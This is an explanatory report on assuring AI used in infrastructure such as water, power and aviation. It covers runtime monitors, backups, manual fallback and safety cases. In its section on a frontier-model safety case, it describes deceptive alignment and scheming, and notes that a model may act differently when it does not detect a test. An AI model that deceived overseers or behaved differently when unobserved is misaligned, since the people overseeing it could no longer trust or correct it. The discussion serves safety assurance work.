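The two sides disagree less about radiation than they seem to. Guerra and Khlaaf defend the assumption that even small doses are harmful as a general basis for protection. Fingleton's position is compatible with that. He objects to deriving strict targets from doses so low that the assumption is very uncertain, and cites a warning from the international radiation protection commission against using it to count deaths at such doses. He doesn't ask regulators to assume that small doses are harmless.

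They disagree more sharply about using AI to write licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing exists so that people reason about the plant and understand why it is safe. Generating the documents faster doesn't serve that purpose, they argue, and even a small error could have serious consequences. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in this work. Fingleton thinks that experts with AI tools could produce simpler safety cases and find hazards sooner. But he too complains that safety cases have become paperwork for the regulator, and he wants them to be useful to operators again.

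Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, suggests testing whether the people responsible for a decision understand the system better or worse after the automation, a test that both sides might accept. Reviewers can mistake a document's fluency for their own understanding, and notice the mistake only when they have to explain the reasoning step by step. Bloomfield offers ways to study this but no results yet, so the evidence doesn't show whether AI drafting helps or harms.

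The hardest case for reform is a safeguard like Hinkley Point C's backup protection system. Fingleton reports its cost but does not estimate how much risk it removes. He wants operators to use more cost-benefit analysis, which works well for an air filter because engineers can calculate the radiation dose it prevents. But the value of a diverse backup depends on the chance that the main system has an undiscovered fault, and nobody can measure that chance precisely for ordinary software, let alone for AI. An analyst who trusts an optimistic estimate will conclude that the backup costs too much and remove it, even though it is the protection that matters most if the estimate is wrong.

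## Monitors, backups and fallback to manual operation

Hinkley Point C has an expensive backup because engineers can't prove that a computer-based protection system has no undiscovered faults. This is even harder to prove for a trained model. Engineers therefore surround the model with simpler parts that can keep the plant safe when the model is wrong, and they keep another way of running the plant for when they have to switch the model off.

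### Two perspectives on assuring AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches. In the "dependability" approach, engineers treat the AI as an untrusted component and put most of the assurance effort into other parts that check it in operation and can override it. In the "trustworthiness" approach, they try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing, analysis and restrictions. EASA's learning assurance mainly follows the trustworthiness approach, as do the proofs about collision-avoidance networks.

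Bloomfield and Rushby prefer dependability because they consider large trained models too opaque to assure directly. Engineers faced a similar problem when they put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems, and they guarded it in much the same way. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) later went further and called the alignment of opaque models "an intractable problem". They want engineers to aim for the safe use of AI rather than for safe AI.

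There is also a good case for working on the AI itself. A guard catches only the hazards it was designed to catch, and it needs a safe action to take. If the AI is often wrong, the guard will keep interrupting the service, and staff may be tempted to disable the guard. Some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian, have no simple check. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and expect most real systems to mix the two approaches. For example, a guard might use some AI and be checked by a simpler guard, with a conventional component as the last layer.

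### The Simplex architecture

A runtime monitor is a simpler, better-assured component that checks another component in operation and can override it. The classic design is the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the system was running. It has an advanced controller that performs well but carries no guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can assure, and a monitor that chooses between them. With a neural network as the advanced controller, it works like this:

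1. The network proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the plant safe if the action went ahead.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.
4. When the plant is safe and stable again, the monitor can return control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes this return switch in its design.

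The simple controller has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to do the job well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For instance, a basic dosing controller could waste coagulant for a day as long as the water stayed safe to drink.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible, which is usually well before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the tank overflows at 5 metres. With the valve fully open and nobody drawing water, the level rises 2 centimetres a minute. The simple controller can only close the valve, which takes ten minutes. If the flow falls steadily during that time, the level rises another 10 centimetres. The monitor checks once a minute, so the level may rise up to 2 centimetres past the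 threshold before the monitor notices. It therefore has to be set to take over at 4.88 metres or lower. If it waited until 4.95 metres, the tank would overflow even though the monitor acted before the limit and the simple controller worked correctly.

For more complicated plants, engineers use reachability analysis, which calculates the states the plant could reach in the near future. They have to design the switching rule separately for each system. If the monitor switches too early, the operator loses much of the AI's benefit.

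With this design, the safety argument now depends on the monitor, the simple controller, the sensors they read, the mechanism that transfers control and the engineers' knowledge of the plant, rather than on the network. For example, if the valve has become stiff and takes 15 minutes to close, switching to the simple controller at 4.88 metres is too late.

A power grid or a communication network has many controllers, which makes the safety argument harder. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which each controller has its own safeguard, and notes that engineers must also reason about how the controllers interact. For example, two neighbouring grid controllers might each pass their own check while both rely on the same reserve power.

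### A flight test on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter used to test experimental flight control. Guardrails had to keep the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force while a pilot deliberately tried to break them.

Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the turn now, and takes the smallest safety margin in that prediction as a score, h. The backup's share of control, λ, then depends on the score:

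λ = e^(−βh)

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The constant β determines how close the aircraft must be to a limit before the backup dominates. When h is large, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. When βh is 0.7, λ is about 0.5. If the pilot then commands a roll of 40 degrees a second to the right and the backup commands 10 degrees a second to the left, the combined command is 15 degrees a second to the right.

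In September 2024 the team completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the team's model assumed. It also bounced gently near the altitude limits as the balance between pilot and backup shifted. A stronger backup would have reduced the bouncing, but the team wanted to leave the pilot some control.

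Fourteen successes are weak statistical evidence. By the rule of three, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in five, even if the tests had been a random sample of real flying. A mathematical proof that the aircraft stays within its limits is stronger evidence, but it applies to a simplified model in which the aircraft is a single point and there is no wind. The overshoots show that the differences between this model and a real aircraft can matter.

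The monitor in these tests also supervised a human pilot rather than an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a related monitor to supervise a neural network, but only in simulation. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), which analyses plans for such a test, VISTA also has safety trips that turn off the experimental controller and restore normal F-16 handling, and a safety pilot stands ready to take over.

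### Safety nets for collision avoidance

If engineers know the right answer for every input in advance, they can find a network's mistakes before it enters service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, uses this idea on two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. One gives horizontal advice and the other vertical advice. The method has four steps:

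1. Engineers start with a table that gives the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters.
2. They train neural networks to reproduce the table.
3. They run the networks at every grid point, and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. These stored corrections are the safety net.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction. If there is none, it uses the network's advice.

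| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system always matches the table at the grid points, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. If engineers consider only the grid points, they don't have to estimate how well the network will do on untested inputs, which is the hardest part of EASA's learning assurance.

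The guarantee is weaker between grid points. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries in the table, while this one rounds to the nearest entry, so the advice can differ. Matching the table also doesn't show that its advice is safe. The study covers far fewer situations than a real system would. For example, the horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The full ACAS Xu would have about 20,000 times as many grid points in each part of its table.

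The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the study compares its results with a table of at least 4 GiB that belongs to a much larger system. Storing one byte of advice for each grid point of the simplified systems would take only about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets take. The study is better evidence that engineers can correct every known error than that they need a neural network to save memory here.

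Most AI in a control room could not have this kind of safety net, because nobody has a complete table of correct answers. A water company that had one for coagulant doses could set doses from the table and would have little need for the model.

### Whether the backup fails at the same time

Even a small overlap between the failures of a main system and its backup makes it much more likely that both will fail together. If each fails independently on one demand in 10,000, both fail on one demand in 100 million. If 1% of the main system's failures also defeat the backup, both fail on one demand in a million, a hundred times as often.

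*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) measured this overlap for software. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it among themselves. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

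The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

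About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, a mistake that the specification did not cause. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

The experiment used students and a single small program, so the tenfold figure does not carry over to other software. Still, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program.

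AI models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. These findings give an operator good reason not to estimate the chance of two models failing together by multiplying their error rates. Both studies used general benchmarks, however, so they don't show how often two models would misread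 the same plant data.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes learned components as especially prone to shared faults and recommends backups that use different algorithms or types of sensor. Such diversity probably helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, point out that the benefit is hard to demonstrate or estimate in a particular case.

A guard that is simple enough to be free of faults largely avoids this difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the probability of both systems failing on a demand is at most the main system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the guard has any fault. If an AI fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard is faulty, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. This holds because a fault-free guard handles every demand correctly, including the ones that are hard for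 the AI. Engineers still have to justify the 1%, and the guard needs correct information. If it reads the same turbidity sensor as the AI, a bad reading can make both fail.

### Cheaper proofs for simple guards

Machine-checked proof can provide much of the confidence that a guard has no faults, but it has usually been too expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

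The effort formal verification takes is now falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every input up to a set size, including those a fuzz test never tries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and fixed some before completing the proofs.

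According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs cover the compiled code running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

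A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, as the software that delayed the thrust reversers in Warsaw did. To prove that a guard for the water tank works, engineers would also have to specify that the level must never exceed 5 metres and describe correctly how the valve behaves. Proofs that take less work make it more practical to build guards that engineers can trust, but they don't make a large neural network any easier to verify.

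### Guards that need AI to perceive the world

A guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise people and vehicles. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), but combining the three did not give it a stable picture of her.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to guard such a car:

| Guard | If the main AI fails to see a pedestrian | How well engineers can assure it |
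|---|---|---|
| Checks the AI's driving decisions against the AI's own picture of the road | The guard misses the pedestrian too | Not well, because it relies on the AI's picture |
| Uses a second, different AI to perceive the road | The second AI may see the pedestrian, but some scenes can defeat both | Weakly |
| Uses conventional software and its own radar to brake in an emergency | The car brakes, perhaps late and hard | Strongly, for the collisions it is designed to prevent |
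| Combines a second AI with the emergency brake | The car may avoid the pedestrian early, and otherwise it brakes | As strongly as the emergency brake, with fewer sudden stops |

Emergency braking mainly prevents forward collisions, which are only some of the 37 categories in one American accident classification. A false alarm can also trigger the brake and cause a car behind to crash. The second AI is useful because it reduces how often the car needs the brake, as a nuclear plant's limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns. The second AI doesn't need strong assurance, because the safety argument still depends on the brake.

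Designers can sometimes change the task so that a conventional guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus on an isolated track, which doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. Grid and water operators can often use a conventional guard without changing the task, because instruments can detect many of their dangerous conditions by measuring values such as frequency, temperature or chlorine level.

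Advice from a language model is harder to check. Conventional software can check some of it, for example by calculating whether a proposed switching plan would overload a line, but not whether a summary of the last shift left out something important. Another AI might be able to, but Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Language models share many errors, so using a second one from another supplier does not meet that standard by itself.

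### Falling back to conventional control

When a monitor stops an AI, something else has to run the process. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems with simple fallbacks. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still fly and land safely. On the railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

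A water company can't respond to a failure by shutting off its supply, so its fallback has to keep treating water, though it may do so less efficiently. The best fallback is often the method the AI replaced, such as the fixed voltage settings that Chubu Electric Power Grid used before 2023.

The handover also has to finish while recovery is still possible. If staff need 40 minutes to call in a colleague and test the water by hand, they have enough time when a tank holds two hours' supply. When a grid's frequency is falling, staff have only seconds, so another automatic system has to take over first. The thresholds that the nine national agencies want for reverting to non-AI systems need to allow for the time a handover takes.

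In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. The power companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

Keeping such people and equipment is expensive. Covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave. To dose by hand, a plant needs a working laboratory, up-to-date dosing tables and staff who have used them recently. The process may run less well while the AI is off for practice, but without practice the staff's skills may fade. A company that justifies an AI system by savings on staff should subtract the cost of the people it still needs for the fallback.

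The cost of staying ready for manual operation is hard to justify in a year without incidents, and some operators have not prepared for it. In May 2021, the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the eastern United States, shut down for five days after a ransomware attack on the company's computers. A year later, the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, alleged that the company had not planned adequately for a manual restart and that this had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. It proposed a fine of nearly $1 million.

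The North American grid standard EOP-008 requires the main grid operators to test their plan for losing a control centre. They must do this every year and run on the backup for at least two hours. This is useful preparation, though the loss of a control centre is much easier to notice than slightly wrong advice from an AI. There appear to be no public figures on how many power or water companies practise running without their AI. The closest evidence is KPMG's survey, which suggests that banks have done little testing of this kind.

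## The safety case and the decision to connect

An operator who has analysed the hazards, tested the AI and prepared a fallback still has to decide whether this work justifies connecting it. In many industries the operator must defend this decision in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed, often after disasters such as the fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

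### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the level in the tank will never exceed 5 metres". Evidence is a record of something people observed or worked out, such as test results or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, so that readers don't have to guess what the test reports are meant to show.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the case defines each term. "Adequately safe", for instance, means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the top claim depends on three smaller claims, one for each hazard. Engineers keep dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly.

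A critic can rebut the argument in a safety case with evidence that a claim is false, such as a past failure of a kind that the case rules out. A critic can also undercut the argument by showing that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim may be true. For example, the engineers may have tested a different pump from the one the claim is about.

### A published fragment for an AI model

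*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) presents part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The top claim is that the model does not lead to a catastrophe. Two claims support it, each about controlling one hazardous event. The first is the model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' goals but would act on different ones if it had the chance. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

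The paper illustrates the reasoning with the weapons hazard. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge because the training data is too large, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they add "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for further measures.

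One objection to this argument is that the top claim could be false even if both smaller claims were true, because a model could cause a catastrophe in some other way, such as a cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues offer the two events only as examples, but a developer making a real safety case would have to show that its list of catastrophic events was complete.

The evidence is also open to challenge. The paper cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming, a form of deceptive behaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. This is good evidence that the training changed behaviour in those tests, but weaker evidence of how a model will behave in service, where the situations differ and the model may act differently because it does not detect a test.

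### What Assurance 2.0 adds

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for safety cases, to make gaps like these harder to miss. In most current cases, the smaller claims make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In the fragment above, a deductive step would need another claim, that no other event could lead to a catastrophe. They call this a side condition, and it needs its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis. If engineers can't make a step deductive, they have to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

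Deductive steps also make confidence easier to quantify. The larger claim can be false only if at least one of the smaller claims is false, so its probability of being false is at most the sum of theirs. If engineers are 99% confident in each of three claims and 95% confident that the list is complete, they can be at least 92% confident in the conclusion. In this example, most of the doubt is about whether the list is complete.

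Assurance 2.0 also has a test for the strength of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a result is correct. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. This sounds convincing until someone asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One published measure of the difference is:

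strength = (P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

If a sound oracle would have a 90% chance of doing well on the old version and an unsound one only a 10% chance, the strength of the evidence is 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 0.8. But if the requirements have changed since, an oracle that is wrong about the new ones could have done just as well on the old version. Both probabilities are then 90%, and the strength is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence in their example has no value. They usually recommend judging these likelihoods as low, medium or high, because considering them matters more than assigning exact figures.

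Engineers must also search for "defeaters", reasons why the case might be wrong, as systematically as they search for hazards. One way is to write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. They record each doubt, then resolve it, change the system or consciously accept it. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. A manager deciding whether to connect an AI could learn more from the record of these doubts than from a report that everything passed.

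The confidence figure may be unreliable. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use prior confidence to shorten testing.

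### Templates for AI safety cases

Writing a safety case from scratch is slow, so researchers have published templates that engineers can fill in. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases and build templates from them. A claim may, for example, state a limit the system must keep to or describe what it can do. The evidence may come from experiments, expert judgement, formal proof or experience in service. The paper's example is an AI that helps a government evaluate tenders.

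Lee, Zhu and colleagues also offer safety-case patterns for four common problems with AI: developers discover a model's abilities only after training, nobody has a reliable set of right answers, the model keeps changing, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a risk becomes acceptable. When there are no reliable answers to test against, the case often has to rest on showing that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. A water company, for example, could compare a dosing model with its human operators. But the researchers point out that often nobody has formally certified the existing method either, so an AI that is no worse may still be unsafe.

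A template can remind engineers of a claim they would have forgotten, but it can also encourage them to fill in boxes without thinking about their own plant. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method exists to allow arguments suited to a particular system. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found in *Safety Cases* that engineers had reported very little reuse of earlier argument patterns, especially between organisations, so there is little experience to draw on.

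### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

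In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers, including a fire risk created by a duct together with a modification for air-to-air refuelling. These design flaws had existed for years. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

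The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion one has already reached. An operator whose AI has worked well for two years has far less evidence than the Nimrod team had, but may be just as tempted to assume the system is safe.

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases more generally. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the shortcomings he listed include cases that companies write only to show compliance, audits that check how a document was produced rather than whether it is right, and documents that nobody updates. The government responded by creating a military aviation authority and changing how it managed airworthiness, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*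 (2009).

### Is the method to blame?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016). In Hawkins's summary, she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias because their writers start by presuming that the system is safe. Companies also tend to write them after the design is finished, when changes are expensive, and to treat them as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research concluding that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

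Defenders reply that other methods are also prone to bias. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why the engineers who review civil aircraft designs would not be equally biased. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message in the debate, mentions companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the bias is common. Aviation standards also prescribe much of the evidence, such as the test coverage for level A software, so applicants have less freedom to choose favourable tests.

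Hawkins accepts the criticisms of current practice but thinks a better process can address them. In his method, engineers look for challenges to each level of the argument before moving to the next. They start while the design can still change, and independent reviewers examine the case at several points. His insulin pump example makes the method clear but does not show that it reduces bias in a real project. Habli and colleagues consider confirmation bias a credible concern but reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

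### Evidence that safety cases work

The best evidence on safety cases comes from British offshore oil and gas, where the government required one for every installation after the Piper Alpha disaster. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published an early study, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which drew partly on surveys by Aberdeen University. Managers reported a clearer focus on the most important risks, and workers said they felt more confident about safety. Many managers also found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. The industry's estimated costs up to the end of 1995 were £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

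The study estimated that the regime had reduced the average risk to a worker by about 70%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. This estimate comes from a sample of the operating companies' own calculations, not from a count of deaths. The effect of the regulations is also hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. Nine of the 21 companies in the management survey said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named the public inquiry into Piper Alpha as the main influence.

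*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, found that releases of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions, fell between 1995 and 2011. The fall was statistically significant after adjusting for each installation's type, age, location and other factors. But the data start after the regulations took effect, so they cannot show how releases changed from the period before. A later official review by the Health and Safety Executive still rated the regime the most effective way to regulate offshore installations. That review relied largely on surveys and workshops with companies, safety representatives and regulators, who all had experience of the regime but also a stake in it.

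Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They point out that a controlled trial would be very expensive, and that most other safety activities have no better evidence. Safety cases are best judged against whatever else the same money would buy. The offshore record suggests that the regime as a whole probably made platforms safer, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from writing safety arguments and how much from the inspections and new equipment that accompanied them.

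### A case for a model and a case for a plant

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that the developers of the most capable models should write safety cases too. Several developers have since adopted the idea, at least as a goal. Their cases differ from what an infrastructure operator needs:

| | Developer's case for a model | Operator's case for a plant |
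|---|---|---|
| System | The model, in many possible uses | The model together with one plant, its staff and its fallback |
| Harms | Mainly catastrophes | Anything from a badly treated batch of water to a regional blackout |
| Typical evidence | Tests for dangerous abilities, tests of alignment, monitoring | Hazard analysis of the plant, trials in stages, tests of the crew, monitor and fallback |
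| Who decides | Usually the developer | The operator and, in some industries, a regulator |

A developer's safety case could be correct and still not address the water company's main hazard, because it may cover only much larger harms. One influential proposal that Feakins and colleagues discuss defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly covers catastrophic and systemic risks. A wrong coagulant dose that made 200 people ill would fall far below such a threshold.

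In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on alignment, filters and investigating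 misuse. Each review therefore applies to a particular setting. A model cleared for staff still needs another review before the public can use it, and by the same logic, clearance for the public doesn't cover connection to a pump or a circuit breaker.

The developer also makes the final decision itself, whereas the operator of a British oil platform cannot override the regulator. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group.

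Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that developers' safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. An operator buying a finished model therefore needs the supplier's test results and also an account of how the supplier trained the model, what weaknesses it found and how it will handle changes.

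### When the model changes

A safety case describes one configuration of a system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on a model that another company owns and may update without notice, so the operator cannot freeze the configuration it has assessed. As the test-oracle example shows, results from the old version may provide no evidence about the parts of the model's behaviour that have changed, and with a large neural network nobody can easily tell which parts those are.

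Parts of the safety case may still apply after an update, such as a hazard analysis of the plant, a proof about the monitor and a practice run of manual operation. Evidence about the model's accuracy and about how well the crew notices its mistakes is more likely to need renewing. Applying aviation's rule for software tools would make this distinction explicit, because it requires a company to show which evidence is still valid after a change.

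How much work an update causes depends on how the operator built the safety argument. Suppose an update makes the AI fail on one demand in 100 instead of one in 1,000. With a guard that is 99% likely to be free of faults, the upper bound on how often both fail together rises from one demand in 100,000 to one in 10,000, which may still be acceptable. An operator with no guard would face the AI's full failure rate of one in 100.

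If a supplier updates its model every month and the operator needs three months to renew the evidence, the safety case will never describe the model in service. The operator can insist on a version that doesn't change, but may then have to run software with known security flaws until it has checked the patch. An operator who can't get such a version has a good reason not to connect the model to anything critical.

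### Who can refuse a connection

In some industries an operator needs a regulator's permission. Since 30 November 1995, it has been illegal to run an offshore installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The regulator accepted all 225 cases for existing installations that it had assessed by then, but Oil & Gas Journal reports that it accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements. The power to refuse can therefore change a design even if the regulator never uses it.

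Aviation authorities must approve the AI in an aircraft's safety systems, and EASA has proposed rules for doing so. Nuclear regulators have similar power over reactors, but an operator can make some changes without prior approval. Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.59, the operator needs approval if, for example, a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers. The operator makes the first assessment of that increase, which is difficult when nobody knows how often the AI will fail.

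The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the system for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

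These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery and lifts. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so a system connected now could go years without having to comply.

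Even then, the Act will let suppliers assess their own compliance for critical infrastructure, so most of these systems will not need an outside body's approval in advance. Authorities can investigate afterwards and order a supplier to correct or withdraw a system. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the supplier planned for the change in its original assessment. This rule is sensible for model updates, but the supplier will usually be the first to judge whether an update is substantial.

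No general federal law in the United States requires a utility to get approval before connecting an AI. The mandatory standards for the power grid come closest in some respects. One of them, CIP-010, requires utilities to test changes to their most important control systems before using them, but the tests cover security controls, not the quality of a model's decisions. Federal drinking water law mainly limits what the water may contain and sets treatment requirements. States review major changes to treatment plants, but software that recommends doses for existing equipment may not need a review.

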